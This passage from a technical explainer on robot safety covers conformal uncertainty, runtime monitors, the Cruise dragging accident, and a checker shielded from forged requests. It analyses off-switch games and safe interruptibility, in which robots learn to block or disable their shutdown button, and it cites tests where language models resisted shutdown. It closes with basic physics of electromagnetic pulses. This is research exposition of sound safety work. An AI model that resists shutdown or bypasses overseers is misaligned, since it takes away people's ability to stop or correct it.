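P(the right action is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, and in all those cases the right action stays in the set. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model produces high scores and large sets, so the robot asks more often.

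The assumption is that the new situation and the examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. This assumption fails when a robot calibrated in a tidy laboratory is sent into a dark, crowded kitchen, or when its camera has slipped since calibration. A robot is most likely to be confused in such conditions, and the 90 per cent figure no longer applies to them.

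The guarantee is also an average over all situations, so a robot could meet it while being right in 99 per cent of easy cases and only 9 per cent of hard ones, if hard cases make up no more than a tenth of the total. The robot can still make confident mistakes, because it acts without asking whenever only one action remains in the set, even if that action is wrong. A task with ten choices, each with an independent 10 per cent error rate, succeeds only 35 per cent of the time, so engineers need to calibrate the method on whole tasks.

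KnowNo is most useful for ambiguous instructions, where the robot perceives the scene correctly but cannot tell what the person wants. It is much weaker against false sensor readings, because it calculates its probabilities from those readings.

### A simple controller that can take over

A runtime monitor doesn't rely on the planner's confidence. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the robot while a much simpler one stands by. Engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the program that switches between the two, so the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody can analyse fully. Engineers also call this approach runtime assurance.

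The switching rule depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the robot safe. Every T seconds, the monitor checks whether all the states the robot could reach in the next T seconds lie inside this region. If they do, it allows the complex controller's command. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. The monitor switches early because the simple controller might not be able to save a robot that is already in danger.

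For a wheeled robot, the simple controller can just brake. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second and its planner can accelerate it at 1 metre per second squared. The monitor checks whether to take over ten times a second. The brakes take a tenth of a second to act, then slow the robot at 2 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the planner accelerates the robot to 1.6 metres per second just before the monitor takes over. The robot then stops 1.0 seconds after the last check that let the planner continue. During that time, a person may be walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second.

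| Part of the required distance | Metres |
|---|---|
| Travel before the next decision | 0.16 |
| Travel before the brakes act | 0.16 |
| Braking | 0.64 |
| The person's approach | 1.60 |
| Largest expected error of the distance sensor | 0.10 |
| Total | 2.66 |

The monitor lets the planner drive on only if the nearest person is more than 2.66 metres away. The same rule stops the robot whether the planner has mistaken the person for a coat stand or accepted a forged order. The rule is so cautious that a robot set to drive at 1.5 metres per second would hardly move in a small kitchen. At 0.3 metres per second the required distance falls below 0.9 metres, so a good monitor slows the robot before it has to stop it. The monitor should also require some extra distance before it returns control to the planner, or the two controllers may alternate several times a second.

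The proof holds only if the numbers in the table are correct. If the distance sensor reports five metres when the person is one metre away, the rule allows motion that leads to a collision. The same can happen if the robot's data about its own condition is wrong. With worn brakes that slow it at only 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 4.6 metres instead of 2.66. The rule also does not catch mistaken instructions, since a robot can carry the wrong patient's medicine down a corridor while keeping a safe distance from everyone.

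A two-legged robot also needs a simple controller that can balance. The learned estimates of whether a Unitree G1 can still stop and stay upright serve as a recoverable region, but they come from simulated trials and don't prove that the robot can stop without falling.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose a planner misses a person once in 1,000 cases and a monitor misses a person once in 100. If the two fail independently, both miss the same person once in 100,000 cases:

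1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Now suppose both programs use the same camera, and it fails once in 2,000 cases, for instance because of glare or dirt. Whenever it fails, both programs miss the person. The joint miss rate is therefore at least 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times worse. Including the cases in which the camera works but both programs still miss the person makes it 51 times worse.

Improving the monitor so that it missed only one person in 1,000 would cut the joint rate by less than 2 per cent, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the camera. Giving the monitor its own sensor, even one that fails just as often as the camera, would cut the joint rate to about 1 in 64,000, roughly 32 times lower than with the shared camera. Sharing a camera has the same effect as a common-cause failure in a two-channel stop circuit.

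Two systems with separate sensors can still fail together because some people are hard to detect. Suppose that one case in 100 is hard, such as a child crouching in dark clothes under a table, and that in these cases the planner misses the person one time in 20 and the monitor one time in two. Their overall miss rates could still be 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, as before. But both would miss the same person in about one case in 4,000, which is 25 times more often than multiplying the overall rates would predict. Engineers can discover this only by testing both systems on the same difficult cases and counting how often both miss.

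According to Business Report, which cites Bloomberg, NVIDIA's planned safety system for humanoids, Halos, combines computers on the robot with sensors outside it, so that one system can override another that misreads a situation. A ceiling camera has a different view from a camera on the robot's head, but how much this helps depends on how often both fail together. The report gives no figures for this.

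### The Cruise accident

An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how an automatic safety response can act on the same misreading of events as the system it is supposed to correct. The accident involved an empty robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from both documents and judged the car's design more severely than they did.

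A pedestrian crossing against the signal had stopped in the lane next to the robotaxi's. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 35 kilometres per hour and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi had been tracking her for more than half a minute. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its planner checked only whether either would cross the robotaxi's own path.

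After the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi's software classified and tracked her only intermittently. The robotaxi began braking a quarter of a second before impact because it detected something in the road ahead. It struck her at about 30 kilometres per hour, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

The car's program called for an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, and a less drastic response after a side collision, in which the car would pull over to the outermost lane to get out of traffic. The program used tracking data from just before the impact to work out where it had occurred. The lidar sensors supplying those data could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the program placed her at the side of the car and selected the pull-over.

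Even this mistake might have been harmless, because the car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the program rejected the spot as a place to stop. One-twentieth of a second after stopping, the car drove off with the woman underneath. It dragged her about six metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body resisted the car's movement, so the left rear wheel began to rotate differently from the others. This mismatch put the car into a degraded state, which it normally enters after a malfunction, and it stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

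The wheel check succeeded because it compared the wheels with one another and did not depend on recognising a person, so it remained valid when the car misjudged its surroundings. But the difference between the wheels became large enough only after about four seconds of dragging, and the check classified it as a problem with the car.

The decision to pull over, by contrast, relied on tracking data that had already failed and on a faulty map. The pull-over was a fallback meant to bring the car to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that this term means only a stable stop, not necessarily the lowest possible risk. Exponent found no sensor or computer failure and no software fault, so a self-check for broken parts would have found nothing.

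The two analyses disagree about the first impact. Exponent calculates that the car could have avoided the woman by braking when she landed 6.5 metres ahead, 0.78 seconds before the impact, but doubts that a human driver could have reacted in time. Koopman stresses the earlier warning signs, when a pedestrian was stuck in traffic beside a moving car. They agree more closely about the second movement. Exponent states that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

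Remote staff in Arizona were available to investigate and connected to the car's video and sound within about five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation before moving would have avoided the dragging entirely. A safety driver in the car might also have prevented it.

A stationary car blocks traffic, and Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to design cars that cleared the road quickly. A short wait still seems acceptable after a collision. Remote confirmation also has limits. The staff had seen the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps, yet the company, relying on their account, first rated the crash as a minor collision. A sensible rule for any robot that has hit something is to stay still unless it has separate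 evidence that nobody is under or against it, or a person who can see the whole scene tells it to move.

### A checker that never receives the request

Glaser, Bodrova and Silver are building the Asimov Box at Princeton University to address another shared weakness. A cleverly worded lie can mislead both the planner and the checker if both receive the user's request. The team borrowed a layout from nuclear inspections, in which the host and the inspector each supply part of the measuring equipment.

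In one design, the robot's language model receives the user's request and plans a sequence of commands. It sends them through a one-way link to a separate checker, which tests them against fixed rules and may change them before passing them to the motors. The checker's only task is to enforce the rules, and it never receives the user's request. A user who claims to be a safety inspector with special permission may persuade the language model, but the claim does not reach the checker.

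Glaser and colleagues' checking procedure, KnowDanger, combines KnowNo with a second method, which uses a store of knowledge to discard interpretations that are possible but unreasonable. If the checker is certain that a plan is safe, the robot carries it out. If the plan is unsafe or the checker can't verify it, the checker drops it without telling the user. If the checker is uncertain, it can order a physical test and then examine the plan again.

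The team's demonstration uses Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Spot is asked to put a metal cube, which may be aluminium or uranium, in a shipping container. It has a scale and a Geiger counter, which detects radiation, and both can reveal what a camera might miss. A false image could mislead the planner but would not change the cube's weight, which is about 340 grams for a solid aluminium cube five centimetres across and about 2.4 kilograms for a uranium cube of the same size.

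To choose a test, the checker estimates its value:

value = probability that the result changes the decision × consequences of that change

The robot runs the test only if it is worth more than it costs. A test whose result could not change the decision is worth nothing, however precise it is. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the cube is uranium, that shipping uranium would do the equivalent of £1 million in harm, and that the scale would always detect it. Weighing the cube is then worth about £1,000, far more than a few seconds of the robot's time.

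The design's strengths also create gaps. The checker never receives the request, so it can't tell whether the robot has picked the cube the user meant. If both cubes are harmless, it will approve the wrong one. Dropping a plan silently also hides the reason from an honest user, who may repeat the order. Nor does dropping a plan by itself put the robot in a safe state, since a robot already holding a heavy load needs an approved way to put it down.

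KnowNo's statistical guarantee is also weakest in this setting, because it assumes that new situations resemble the calibration examples, and a hostile user can choose situations that don't. The April 2026 presentation describes a concept and a prototype but gives no error rates, so it is too early to say how often the checker would let a dangerous plan through or block a harmless one.

### When most stops are unnecessary

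Most of a monitor's stops can be unnecessary even if it detects nearly every danger. Suppose one hour in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor detects 99 per cent of dangerous hours but also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe ones. On average, 10,000 hours include one dangerous hour, which the monitor almost always detects. The other 9,999 hours produce about 100 false alarms, so only about one stop in 100 is warranted.

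In general, if b is the share of dangerous hours, s the share of those that the monitor detects and f the false-alarm rate in safe hours, the share of stops that are warranted is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

With these figures, 0.98 per cent of stops are warranted. A detector that caught every case warranting a stop, but had the same false-alarm rate, would raise this only to 0.99 per cent. For half the stops to be warranted, the engineers would have to reduce false alarms to about one in 10,000 hours.

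Even the original false-alarm rate of 1 per cent an hour is hard to achieve. A monitor that checks the robot 20 times a second makes 72,000 checks an hour. If errors in those checks are independent, no more than about one check in seven million can give a false alarm. Engineers often reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious readings in a row, but each extra reading delays a necessary stop.

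A robot that runs for 4,000 hours a year would stop needlessly about 40 times a year and with good reason once every two and a half years. Its operator would learn to press reset without looking. The dancers in the study by Benford and colleagues had a mild version of this experience. Their robot arms froze whenever a movement exceeded the manufacturer's limits, and the dancers tried to learn those limits to avoid setting off the freeze.

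If operators dismiss nine alarms in ten without checking, a monitor that detects 99 per cent of dangerous hours protects people in only about 10 per cent of them. A less sensitive monitor with fewer false alarms could protect people better. If it detected 90 per cent of dangerous hours and gave a false alarm once in 1,000 safe hours, about one in 12 of its stops would be justified, and its operator would have four unnecessary stops a year to investigate instead of 40.

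Low accuracy alone doesn't justify switching a monitor off. If an unnecessary stop costs £10 in lost time and an unstopped danger costs £100,000 on average, stopping pays whenever the chance of danger is above one in 10,000. An alarm that is right once in 100 times far exceeds that threshold. But the operator experiences the 99 unnecessary stops and may never see the accident that the other stop prevents.

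The consequences of an alarm also depend on how the robot responds. A wheeled robot can slow to a crawl at the first suspicious reading and stop only if a separate sensor confirms it, so most false alarms delay it by a few seconds. Stopping a humanoid or a drone requires stronger evidence, because the robot can fall and injure someone.

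## Whether a robot has reason to accept being switched off

A robot might interfere after a person or a monitor decides to stop it, but only if it meets two conditions. It must be able to affect its own stop, for instance by blocking the way to the button or changing the program that receives the shutdown command. It must also choose its actions by how well they serve a goal, either by planning ahead or by learning from rewards. Most robots can't interfere. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can't guard its switch, and its program doesn't compute what happens after someone presses it.

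A robot can have reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats co-author Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee scores nothing if someone switches it off on the way, so a plan that keeps people away from the switch can score higher than one that doesn't.

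A robot can learn by accident to keep people from switching it off. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a robot that earns rewards for correct work, occasionally tries a random action, and is sometimes stopped by people. In one trial it happens to block access to the button, so the trial runs longer and the robot earns more reward. From then on, it favours that action. The robot doesn't have to detect the button to learn this kind of behaviour, since locking the door to the room would lengthen the trial just as well.

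Some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds little sign that such resistance is widespread. *ShutdownMod* (2026) reports that this resistance is still hard to measure in realistic settings.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the problem to a game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. She can tell whether U is positive or negative, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Its goal is to produce as much value for her as it can. It moves first and has three options:

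1. It acts at once and bypasses the switch, which yields U.
2. It switches itself off, which yields 0.
3. It announces the action and waits. The person then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Acting is worth the average of U, written E[U], so without the third option the robot would get E[U] or 0, whichever is larger. A rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. That average can't be lower than either alternative:

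E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks the bad cases. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, entirely because of the information in her decision. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of the action's value, waiting would yield only 1, and the robot would do better to protect its switch.

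People make mistakes, however. If she makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × 10 × q = 6 − 10q

This is more than 2 as long as q is below 0.4. A more confident robot tolerates far less error:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot waits while q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10q | 0.4 |
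| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10q | 0.1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10q | 0.01 |

When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as here, the robot waits only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. This is sensible if the robot's estimate is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

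The rule fails when the robot is overconfident. Suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being good, but the robot estimates 99 per cent, and the person errs once in 20 decisions. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it acts without waiting for her decision. At the true 60 per cent, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5.5, so the robot should have waited.

A designer can restore some of the robot's reason to accept being switched off by giving rare harms their full weight. If the bad outcome counts as a loss of 500 instead of 10, even the robot that computes a 99 per cent chance of a good outcome waits for the decision of anyone who errs less than about a third of the time. This works only if the robot's model includes the harm.

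Later work has relaxed the game's assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of robot beliefs and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon model people who reason imperfectly, and find that the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person values.

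Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot with too little confidence produces less value for its owner, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, so making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem. Their game covers only a single decision, in which the person is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide alone.

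### When the robot's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if a programmer has made a mistake. In its example, an action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to a person, while a safe alternative is always worth 1. The robot has to infer from the person's orders which value applies. In one robot in ten, a sign error in the formula turns the −50 into +54.

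The faulty robot values the action at either 2 or 54. Both beat the safe alternative, so its uncertainty about what she wants no longer affects its choice. It ignores her order, and in 5 per cent of all cases the result is a loss of 50. This lowers the average to about −1 at best, even though nine robots in ten work correctly.

A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot calculates a value of 54 for carrying on and 0 for stopping. If its makers force it to shut down on command, the person can order the safe alternative and then shut down any robot that disobeys. She gets 1 from each working robot and 0 from each faulty one, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which the command never reaches it, it takes that route, and the losses return.

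Carey also considers rewarding the robot for stopping. If the reward is too large, the working robots shut down too, and nobody gets any work out of them. If it exactly matches the reward the robot expected from continuing, even a slight disadvantage to avoiding the button keeps the robot from doing so, but a slight benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's parts, makes the robot avoid it.

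None of this refutes the off-switch theorem, because it assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a robot with a wrong model to future work. Carey objects that people need a shutdown button mainly when such assumptions have failed. He recommends a small, simple module that engineers can verify and that can stop the robot despite large errors in the rest of its program. His argument is convincing for a last-resort stop. The game shows why a correctly built robot would cooperate, but a person who reaches for the button usually suspects that something in the robot is wrong.

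The opposite worry is that a robot can be too obedient. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that follows every order with one that infers its owner's preferences from her orders and acts on those. If the owner sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model of her is correct, the inferring robot does better on average and obeys only the orders that are best for her. For instance, a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is driving too fast in snow, but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) add that machines are sometimes wrong too, so operators should not always accept a refusal.

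Milli and colleagues gave simulated robots wrong models of what their owner cared about. Robots whose models left out some of those things obeyed less than they should have, and some produced less value than a robot that always followed orders. For example, a cleaning robot's model might cover dirt, time and battery charge but not noise. If its owner tells it to stop vacuuming beside a sleeping baby, no preference in the model explains the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake. Robots whose models included everything the owner cared about, plus some irrelevant things, obeyed more than necessary but still produced more value than the robot that always followed orders.

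They also propose a test for whether the robot's model leaves out some of the person's preferences. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulation, and checks how often its own inference from each order would have led to the same action. If the model is good, the two should nearly always match. If they don't, the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this check improved the results of robots with incomplete models and did not worsen the results of the others.

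Carey points out a gap in the test. Suppose a programming error gives two different actions the same label. The robot predicts the label perfectly and passes, but then always carries out the worse action. If the better action was to shut down, the robot will permanently ignore orders to do so.

A robot cannot always infer a person's goal from her actions, even if she makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when one action is the best choice for two different goals, watching her take it leaves the robot unsure which goal she has.

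### When each side has different information

The person in the off-switch game has all the information that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, a person asks a software assistant to delete some files, and the assistant obtains code for the job. Only she can see whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant can see whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

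| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, she must decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is +2, so she agrees. With these choices, the overall average is 1.

If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, she still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four outcomes are +3, −1, 0 and +5, which average 1.75. Both of them do better when the assistant bypasses her on legacy code, even though she is perfectly rational and they share a goal.

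Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is among the assistant's best strategies if the person has all of its information, and that the assistant never needs to ask if it has all of hers. When each has information the other lacks, telling the person more can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three operating-system versions, the person at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the assistant always asks. Showing her the full number raises the average result from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant's best strategy is then to ask less often. Letting the assistant send her a short message can also reduce how often it asks. If it can pass on everything it has observed, it can always ask without lowering the average result.

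These examples are constructed, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often similar cases arise in practice. They also assume that asking has no downside. The result still bears on robots, which often have sensors that people lack. A robot holding up a shelf may detect through its force sensors that the shelf will fall on someone if it lets go. It could then be right to delay a stop. But a robot with a broken force sensor may wrongly infer the same danger and refuse to stop, and the person at the button can't tell which refusal is justified. The robot should therefore report what it has measured and leave the decision to her.

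### Training that leaves the stop out

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two alternatives to making a robot uncertain about human preferences. Designers can adjust its rewards so that it is indifferent between shutting down and carrying on, or they can keep it ignorant, so that it acts as if no shutdown will ever happen. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system that chooses between acting and asking, and learns from its rewards when to ask. This system doesn't need built-in uncertainty either, but a mistake in its rewards could undo the effect.

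In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner wanted the boxes brought in. A robot could learn to disable its shutdown button by the same process.

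"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating a stop as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than as an event in the world. It calls a robot safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, the robot still learns to do what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether a robot meets this definition depends on how it updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of Q-values. Each Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward for taking action a in situation s. After each step, the method moves the estimate towards a target made up of the reward just received, r, and the discounted value of the next situation, s′:

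- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q-value available in s′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q-value of the action the robot actually takes in s′)

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the reward r is 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, the best next action is worth 10 and a forced halt is worth 0. Q-learning uses a target of 9 whether or not someone halts the robot, because it always counts the best action available. Sarsa's target is 9 without the halt and 0 with it. If people halt the robot half the time, Sarsa's estimate falls towards 4.5, and the robot learns to avoid places where people halt it. To prevent this, Orseau and Armstrong make a small change to Sarsa so that, after a halt, it uses an action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the forced one.

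*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which includes a small test environment with an off switch, lists both policy-gradient methods and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though a simple change can sometimes fix this. Engineers train many walking robots with policy-gradient methods, but usually in simulation, and a robot that no longer learns after delivery can't learn from real stops to avoid them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition of safe interruptibility to several robots that learn together.

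Orseau and Armstrong also modified an idealised learner that can cope with any predictable world a computer could simulate, and proved that it is safely interruptible in a weaker, long-run average sense. The modified learner is a counter-example to the claim that any sufficiently capable learner must resist shutdown, but nobody could build it.

Orseau and Armstrong's proofs require that the robot sometimes ignore stop commands. To learn the task fully, the robot has to keep trying every action in every situation, and a stop that always worked could prevent that. The probability of ignoring a command shrinks over time, but under one schedule that they allow, a robot that has been in a situation 10,000 times may still ignore one command in 100 there. No emergency stop could meet this condition, because a hard-wired stop must work every time, even if the robot learns its task less well as a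 result.

A robot that acts as if nobody will ever stop it also doesn't prepare to be stopped. A kitchen robot trained by Orseau and Armstrong's method, for example, could be holding a pan of boiling water when someone switches it off. They mention a machine that people switch off at two o'clock every night. Such a machine should leave its work in good order beforehand, and they suspect that this needs a completely different solution.

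### A simulated world behind the button

Riedl and Harrison propose hiding the stop from the robot's learning program. When someone presses the button, the physical robot halts and a person can steer it by remote control. At the same time, the program's input switches from the real sensors to a simulation of the same surroundings, where its motor commands move a simulated body and it continues to collect rewards. Because the program registers no loss of reward, it has nothing to gain from disabling the button.

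Returning to the real world is harder, because the person may have moved the robot. Riedl and Harrison use two copies of the program. One drives the real robot back to its work without learning, while the other keeps learning in the simulation. When the real robot reaches a place that offers the highest reward it has ever received, the simulation ends and the learning copy takes over the real body.

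They tested this in a small grid world with a Q-learning robot that earned 10 points for each step at its workplace and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked round the grid and occasionally pressed the button, after which the robot moved away from its workplace under remote control. The robot could go to the button and disable it. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

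| Situation | Reward the robot recorded | Did it disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pressed the button | 9,967 | No |
| Presses began after training | 5,655 | No |
| Presses during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Presses during training, with the simulation and two-stage return | 9,967 | No |
| The same, but with an immediate return | 9,758 | No |

In the third case, the robot gave up only 22 points to get rid of the button, even though Q-learning is safely interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's sense. This is probably because their result applies when the program records a stop as its own choice of action. Here the remote control moved the robot to another square, and the program probably recorded that as something that happens at the workplace.

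The two-stage return was essential. With an immediate return, the robot lost some reward on its way back to work. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button and removed the penalty for being elsewhere, the robot with the immediate return disabled the button every time, while the robot with the full method still did not.

The robot's perfect score in the fourth case is misleading because the robot spent 263 steps away from its workplace or travelling back to it. The method deliberately confuses the robot, which is harmless while the program has no control over the real body, but the simulation must be extremely good. The robot can learn to avoid the button if work is harder in the simulation than in reality, and to press it if work is easier. A kitchen with people in it is hard to simulate accurately, unlike a grid. Riedl and Harrison do not prove that the method always works, and they state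 that it guarantees nothing if the robot can inspect and change its own code or circuits.

### Keeping the stop out of reach

All these designs depend on some part of the robot's software being correct, whether its probabilities, its rewards or its simulated world. A hard-wired stop doesn't depend on the software, so the robot's motives matter only if it can prevent the stop's contacts from opening.

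The stop controls for a robot with arms have to be physically out of its reach. The robot may be able to touch a button on its own body, hold a door shut or stand between a person and the wall switch. Designers can mount a second button outside its working area, put the stop circuit in a locked housing, and keep the robot's main computer from changing the settings of the safety controller or of a runtime monitor.

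Fail-safe wiring offers some protection against tampering as well as accidents. If the robot cuts the cable to a normally closed stop button or blocks the heartbeat signal, it stops itself. To keep running, it would have to bridge the button's contacts or forge the heartbeat. To prevent forgery, the receiver should keep its secret key in a separate unit that the robot's main computer can't read.

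These measures keep the robot from interfering with the stop, but a robot that talks can still give its operator a reason to wait. That reason may be false even if the robot's program has computed that it is true. An expiring permission to run helps here too, if a separate timer enforces it, because the robot then stops if the operator hesitates and keeps running only if the operator deliberately renews the permission.

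## How an electromagnetic pulse disables electronics

A robot's own wires pick up energy from an electromagnetic pulse, so the pulse doesn't depend on a working button, receiver or program. The pulse's changing electric field pushes the electrons in the wires back and forth, which produces a voltage. If enough of that voltage reaches a chip, it can change a stored value, make the chip short-circuit its own power supply, or destroy the chip.

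### Three kinds of pulse

The largest pulse comes from a nuclear explosion in space or the upper atmosphere. *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010) puts the minimum altitude at about 30 kilometres. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths, which makes the electrons radiate. This produces the first and fastest part of the pulse, E1. A weaker part, E2, follows and resembles the field of a lightning strike. The fireball and the heated air beneath it also distort the Earth's magnetic field, which produces the slowest part, E3.

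Brouillette (2021), in *Physical Characteristics of HEMP Waveform Benchmarks for Use in Assessing Susceptibilities*, set levels for testing civilian equipment while he was US Secretary of Energy:

| Part | Peak field | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 50,000 volts per metre (V/m) | Rises in 2.5 nanoseconds, lasts about 23 |
| E2 | 100 V/m | Fades over about a millisecond |
| E3, "blast" | 80 volts per kilometre | Peaks after about a second |
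| E3, "heave" | 50 volts per kilometre | Peaks after about 25 seconds |

These levels are twice what the Department of Energy expected from a real attack, to allow for errors in its models. The E1 curve comes from an international standard. IEC's *Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC)* (2025) has since revised that standard and added new information on how E1 varies across the Earth's surface.

E3 induces a voltage that grows with the length of the conductor. A field of 80 volts per kilometre produces 8,000 volts along a 100-kilometre power line, but only 0.08 volts across a robot one metre long. The Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices* (2008) therefore predicts that small, isolated systems would be affected mainly by E1. A robot is not isolated while it is charging, because its cable connects it to the grid.

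A directed microwave beam covers a much smaller area and concentrates its energy near one frequency. Short-range pulse generators spread their energy over a wide band of frequencies, in pulses that can last less than a billionth of a second and repeat for minutes. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference (IEMI) and Its Impact on the U.S. Power Grid* (Radasky and Savage, 2010) explains how this difference affects the target. The microwave beam often causes permanent damage, but only to targets sensitive at its frequency. A wideband pulse is more likely to include a frequency to which the target is sensitive, but it delivers little energy there, so it tends to cause temporary faults.

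The peak field alone is a poor guide to the energy delivered, which also depends on how long the field lasts. The power passing through each square metre is E²/377, where E is the field in volts per metre and 377 ohms is the impedance of free space. The E1 benchmark reaches 6.6 million watts per square metre, but so briefly that it delivers only 0.114 joules per square metre. A steady beam of 495 V/m carries 650 watts per square metre and delivers the same energy in less than a fifth of a millisecond. A 10,000 V/m pulse that lasts 0.2 nanoseconds delivers about 1/2,000 of E1's energy.

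### How the energy gets in

Energy can enter through parts meant to receive signals, such as a radio antenna or a satellite-navigation receiver, which engineers call front-door coupling. Navigation receivers are especially vulnerable because they amplify extremely weak signals. In back-door coupling, the energy enters through power cables, motor leads, seams in the casing, ventilation slots or gaps around joints. A robot has many such openings, and its limbs contain long runs of cable.

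A wire picks up a field best when its length suits the wavelength, which is the speed of light divided by the frequency. At 2.45 gigahertz (GHz), the frequency of a microwave oven, the wavelength is 12.2 centimetres, and a wire half that long resonates. Jafari and Anbarjafari (2026), in *A Multi-Physics Simulation Framework for High-Power Microwave Counter-Unmanned Aerial System Design*, modelled this effect in the wiring of small drones. Away from resonance, a wire of length L in a field E picks up at most

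V = E × L/2

For a six-centimetre wire at 300 V/m, this gives 9 volts. The model assumes that resonance multiplies the voltage five- to tenfold and puts the result at about 45 volts. The insulating layer in the transistors that control a drone's motors breaks down at 20 to 40 volts.

Longer cables respond to a wider range of frequencies. For a one-metre cable at the worst possible angle, Radasky and Savage approximate the voltage as the field multiplied by an effective length in metres of

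0.36 × f^(−0.69)

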